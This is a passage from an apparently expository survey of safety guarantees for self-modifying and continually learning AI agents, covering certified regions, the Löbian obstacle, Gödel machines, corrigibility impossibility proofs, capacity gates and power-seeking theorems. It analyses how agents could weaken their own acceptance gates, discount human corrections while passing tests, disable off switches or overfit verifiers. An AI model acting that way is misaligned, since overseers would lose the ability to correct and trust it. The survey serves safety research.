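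Finally, a good policy for the new task may not lie inside the box. A box that contains only the original parameters is safe but permits no learning, and even a large box may exclude the parameters the new task needs. On a digit-recognition benchmark, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues made the box as large as possible, and their classifier averaged only 20% accuracy on the next task. Accuracy rose to 73% when they used some data from that task to decide which parameters could stay fixed.

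A certified region can also grow. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study cars and drones whose dynamics are not fully known. They allow a policy only if it avoids harm and returns to a known safe set under every model that still fits the data. As the vehicle gathers data, it rules out models, and more policies qualify. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the vehicle stays safe throughout and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely.

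That proof requires an initial safe set and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be. The region can expand only through safe policies. If unsafe policies separate a better policy from the current one, the vehicle will never find it.

### What large models would need

For a language-model agent, nobody can list every transcript in which some action would be unsafe. Engineers could certify a box on a sample of transcripts, but the guarantee would be statistical and apply only to transcripts like those in the sample.

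Interval bounds would also have to become much tighter. Checking a box with them takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally, but the bounds loosen with depth, and changes to the early layers loosen them most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen.

Their tests with language models avoided the problem by leaving the models unchanged. They used the models only to turn text into numbers, and certified a single layer on top that classified the text as hateful or harmless, or judged its sentiment. The certificates gave useful lower limits on how accurate the classifier would remain on its original task. An operator could use the same design for a small, regularly updated classifier that decides which tool calls need human approval, but the certificate would not cover updates to the model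 that proposes the calls.

Researchers have tried similar restrictions inside language models without such a proof. The method in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the model's answers to harmful prompts. It calculates these directions once, before fine-tuning, and then keeps only the part of each update that lies along them.

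Researchers may not be able to reliably identify the weights to protect. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for safety, but could not reproduce the results of one. They applied the other three to ten sets of harmful prompts and measured how much the selected parts overlapped. In most cases, only 28% to 72% of the parts selected for at least one set were selected for all ten, and in one case 1% were. The overlap fell further when they excluded parts that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

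Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that protecting a fixed set of directions would not be enough, even if researchers found the right ones. In their mathematical model, fine-tuning starts in a harmless direction, but the curvature of the training objective bends its path towards weights that matter for safety. Early in training, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply the loss by 16.

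The proof for a certified box covers every point inside it, whatever path training takes, so it does not have this weakness. But the box must be large enough to contain a useful update. The largest networks in the SafeAdapt experiments had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

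## Agents that modify themselves or build successors

A certified region works because engineers set its limits and a program enforces them. But an agent that can rewrite its code, retrain itself or launch new agents chooses the next policy. To keep meeting a safety requirement after such a change, the agent has to judge whether the new policy is safe, even if that policy is more capable than its own.

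### Vingean reflection

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its exact moves. If they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. *Vingean reflection*, a LessWrong article, uses this example to explain how to reason about an agent without predicting what it will do. The term refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters much smarter than himself.

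Because an agent in this position cannot list its successor's actions and check each one, it can only reason about a property, such as "takes an action only after proving it safe", and show that any successor with that property is safe. The article's rule is that the agent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action the successor takes is safe". An all-policies guarantee has the same form, but here the agent itself has to find the proof, and the proof may concern a successor that reasons exactly as the agent does.

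### The Löbian obstacle

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in a technical report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, announced the report in *New report* (2015). The difficulty is easiest to see in an agent that acts only on proofs.

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster, and reasons as follows:

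1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The problem is step 2, which the agent can accept only if it has a proof in T of "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ. To establish step 2 for every action, the agent would therefore have to prove each action safe in advance, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

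Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we extend T with the assumption that φ is false, the extended system can prove that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving that the extended system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the extended system is therefore inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

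The same argument applies if the agent builds nothing and keeps running, because tomorrow's version of it is also a successor that acts on proofs in T.

### Ways round the obstacle

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. If the agent's system T consists of a smaller system S plus the axiom "whatever S proves is true", the agent can prove in T that a successor using S is safe. But each generation gives up one such axiom, so an agent that starts with ten can approve ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the last.

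Adding "whatever T proves is true" to T itself does not work, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove every statement, including false ones. According to the Alignment Forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle*, weaker repairs can lead to endless procrastination. Suppose an agent must back up a database at some point, with no deadline. Each day's version puts off the backup because it trusts the next version to make it, so no version ever does. A deadline prevents this failure, since the last version before the deadline has no successor to rely on.

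Another option is to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, though the AI it produces can still become very powerful. For an agent that acts on proofs, the fixed part could be the proof checker. Engineers would decide from outside that T is trustworthy, so the agent would not have to prove that. The agent could then improve everything except the checker.

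More recent work replaces proof with probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong noted that Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for an agent that reasons probabilistically, but he did not show that such an agent would preserve its properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results on preserving properties for agents that maximise expected utility. In that paper, a property "tiles" if each version of the agent passes it on to the next.

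One of their assumptions is that the agent knows which choice its later self will find best. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allow this knowledge to be approximate and show that the error carries over to the final result without growing. The error must still shrink towards zero as the agent learns for tiling to succeed. Tiling also preserves bad properties as reliably as good ones, so an agent whose goals ignore some harm would approve a successor that ignores it too.

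### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ability to self-modify does not harm a perfect optimiser, provided it foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this is no longer true if the agent's choices can be slightly worse than optimal.

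Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and values each step at γ times the one before. Suppose it may accept any choice within ε of the best. After t steps of possible self-modification, the most it can have lost of the value still available is

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total available is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.6 at the 40th and the full 10 by the 67th. Discounting reduces a loss of 10 that lies 66 steps ahead to about 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a rewrite that loses all the value available from then on.

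Inaccurate goals do not have this effect if the agent optimises perfectly. An error of 0.01 in its utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2, however long it runs. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. They also assume that no human can correct the agent. The result shows that a small tolerance for error in each decision does not guarantee a small loss later.

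### Gödel machines and their statistical descendants

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2005, requires a proof for each rewrite. It runs an ordinary program alongside a search for proofs. It may change any part of itself, including the proof search, once it has proved that changing now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

The Gödel machine never has to evaluate arbitrary programs, because it changes itself only when it finds a proof that the change will raise its utility. This makes it cautious, but it may also never improve, since most useful changes to a large neural network come with no proof. A rewrite that replaces the proof search also brings back the Löbian obstacle, because the rewrite's value depends on whether the new search's proofs are reliable. A proof that utility will rise protects people only if the utility function includes harm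 to them.

Later systems test their changes instead of proving them beneficial. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) contrasts the Gödel machine with open-ended systems that edit their own code and tools to raise benchmark scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one such system. Testing allows many more changes than requiring proof does, but it shows only how a version behaved on the test tasks. An agent that keeps choosing the highest-scoring version can overfit the test, as a human developer can.

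### No algorithm can check every modified agent

An attacker could rewrite an agent without proving or testing anything. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) asks whether anyone could check the rewritten agent. An agent is corrigible if it shuts down on request, does not block or press its own off switch, builds only corrigible successors, and otherwise pursues its task.

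Nayebi proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has a nonzero probability of ever violating corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program in the background, does nothing until it stops, and then disables its own off switch. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

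This rules out an algorithm that is always right and always gives an answer, but not a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", as verifiers based on interval bounds do for neural networks. Proofs about a particular agent are also still possible. If the maintenance agent can only read, for example, it is easy to prove that it never deletes anything.

The impossibility also depends on asking whether a violation will ever occur, with no limit on the number of steps. Over a fixed number of steps, a program could in principle check every combination of random choices. Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, and that cryptographic proofs can show whether the model is safe without revealing anything else about its weights.

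The claim about speed seems too strong for arbitrary agents. Suppose an agent picks true or false at random for each variable in a logical formula, and misbehaves only if the formula comes out true. The agent is safe exactly when no assignment of values makes the formula true, so a fast test for all such agents would solve NP-complete problems quickly. Sampling can efficiently show that the risk is probably below 1%, but it cannot distinguish a risk of zero from a risk of one in a trillion.

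### Designing the agent so that its successors inherit the rules

Nayebi mainly proposes designing the agent so that nobody has to check arbitrary agents. The agent has five separate objectives: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on the others. Every agent it launches must inherit the same objectives.

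For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for human approval. A second theorem covers many decisions and allows for errors in the learned objectives, but it does not yet give a strong guarantee for a long-running agent. The safety margins it requires are possible only if the agent values each step at less than a ninth of the one before. Even then, the bound on the probability of failure grows quickly with the number of decisions. If the agent values each step at a tenth of the one before, the bound is about a billion times larger for ten decisions than for one.

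### Must a certified system stop evolving?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that lasting certification is possible only for systems that no longer change what they compute. The argument uses Rice's theorem. For any property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide which programs have it, unless all of them do or none do.

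An update rule turns any program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given rule leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The theorem assumes that the result of an update depends only on what the old program computes, that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never responds counts as unsafe both before and after the update.

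The theorem is correct, but the broader conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose a program responds to each request by reading some number of files, making a quick edit or deleting something. It is safe if it answers every request and never deletes. The update rule makes these changes:

- Reading n files becomes reading n + 1 files.
- A quick edit becomes a deletion.
- A deletion stays a deletion.

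This rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can classify every program correctly. But an agent that starts by reading one file per request will read two after the first update, three after the second, and so on. It keeps changing but never deletes anything, and a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that Rice's theorem may not apply if an agent's update rule allows only a small, fixed set of changes, though this sacrifices some self-improvement. A sound shield also avoids the theorem, because every program is safe behind the shield and the theorem covers only properties that some programs have and others lack. This is why Moon and Varshney could prove containment without assuming anything about the AI.

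Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors cannot solve the problem. A supervisor that can audit a general AI must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for a supervisor that has to judge everything an agent might do, but a small, fixed program can enforce a list of permitted actions or check a proof the agent provides.

Another theorem concerns verifiers that test an agent on only finitely many inputs and approve it if it behaves correctly on all of them. For any such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions of the agent that behave well on the tested inputs and badly on all others. The construction uses the test inputs, so an agent could exploit it only if it knew or could predict them. The construction also does not apply to verifiers that analyse the network's weights, because such verifiers can cover infinitely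 many inputs at once.

### Capacity limits for agents that improve themselves

Wang, Dorchen and Jin ask the related question of when an agent that modifies itself can still trust what it learns from data. Their answer depends on the capacity of the family of predictors the agent could reach. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

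Suppose an agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can produce any pattern of yes/no labels on two points, but not on three. One of degree 9 can produce any pattern on ten. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, it can eventually match any finite set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that it had learned anything.

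Wang and colleagues define the policy-reachable envelope as the set of all predictors that the agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that self-modification preserves learning guarantees that hold for any data distribution if and only if this envelope has bounded capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because an endless series of versions, each containing a single fixed predictor and so having zero capacity, could together match any labels.

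They also propose a rule for accepting changes, called Two-Gate:

- **Validation gate:** the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- **Capacity gate:** the new version must stay within a family of limited capacity K, which somebody fixed before seeing the validation data.

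Measurement error can account for at most 2e of the fall, so the true error falls by at least τ. With high probability, this holds for every accepted change, even if the agent uses the same validation data each time. This minimum fall also limits how many changes the agent can make. If the error starts at 30%, the best reachable error is 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

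The guarantee can require a lot of data. Ignoring constant factors, e is about √(K/n) for n validation examples. With K = 100 and 10,000 examples, e is about 0.1, so the measured error has to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, the required drop is just over two percentage points.

An agent with finite memory always has bounded capacity, because b bits can describe at most 2ᵇ predictors, and a set of that size has capacity at most b. But a gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the guarantee is useless unless the agent has many billions of examples. An agent that exceeds the limit may still learn, because the theorem covers the worst possible data. Large neural networks often learn well from far fewer examples than the theorem would require.

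The theorem also concerns average prediction error, not the probability of harm. A classifier that is right about 99.9% of commands may still approve one that deletes a database. The proof assumes that the data come independently from one fixed distribution, but an agent's actions can change the situations it faces.

The guarantee also requires the gates to stay in place. If the agent can rewrite them, it may have an incentive to weaken them, and any gate added to protect them would need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

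In their later paper on agentic safety, Wang and colleagues extend the concern to human correction. They call an agent teachable if it can still learn from new feedback after any changes it is allowed to make. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually give the corrections less weight. It could keep improving at its task and pass every behavioural test while each correction has less effect.

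### What power-seeking theorems cover

Power-seeking theorems are also general results about AI policies, but they neither provide a safety guarantee nor rule one out. Suppose an agent can shut down now or stay on and choose one of three jobs. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

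*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves that, under certain symmetries in the environment, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" counts the ways of rearranging rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result beyond perfect optimisers to any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

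These theorems cover the choices favoured by many possible goals, not every policy the agent could run. In the example, the agent could always run a policy that shuts down immediately, so the theorem does not show that every policy stays on. It also does not show what a particular trained policy does, because that policy may have learned any of the 24 orders or may not pursue a fixed reward at all.

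Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems are little help in predicting how a given agent will behave, because training does not assign goals by rearranging rewards at random. For example, a kind person could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of the crimes, but that does not make a crime likely.

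The result can also depend on how the model represents shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can never leave. With nine such states and three jobs, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements, so the same counting favours shutdown. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like ordinary shutdown, counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

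Thorstad is less convincing when he cites language models' moral understanding as evidence that badly mistaken goals are unlikely. His example is GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. Experiments in fine-tuning models on insecure code showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so a good answer from one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave.
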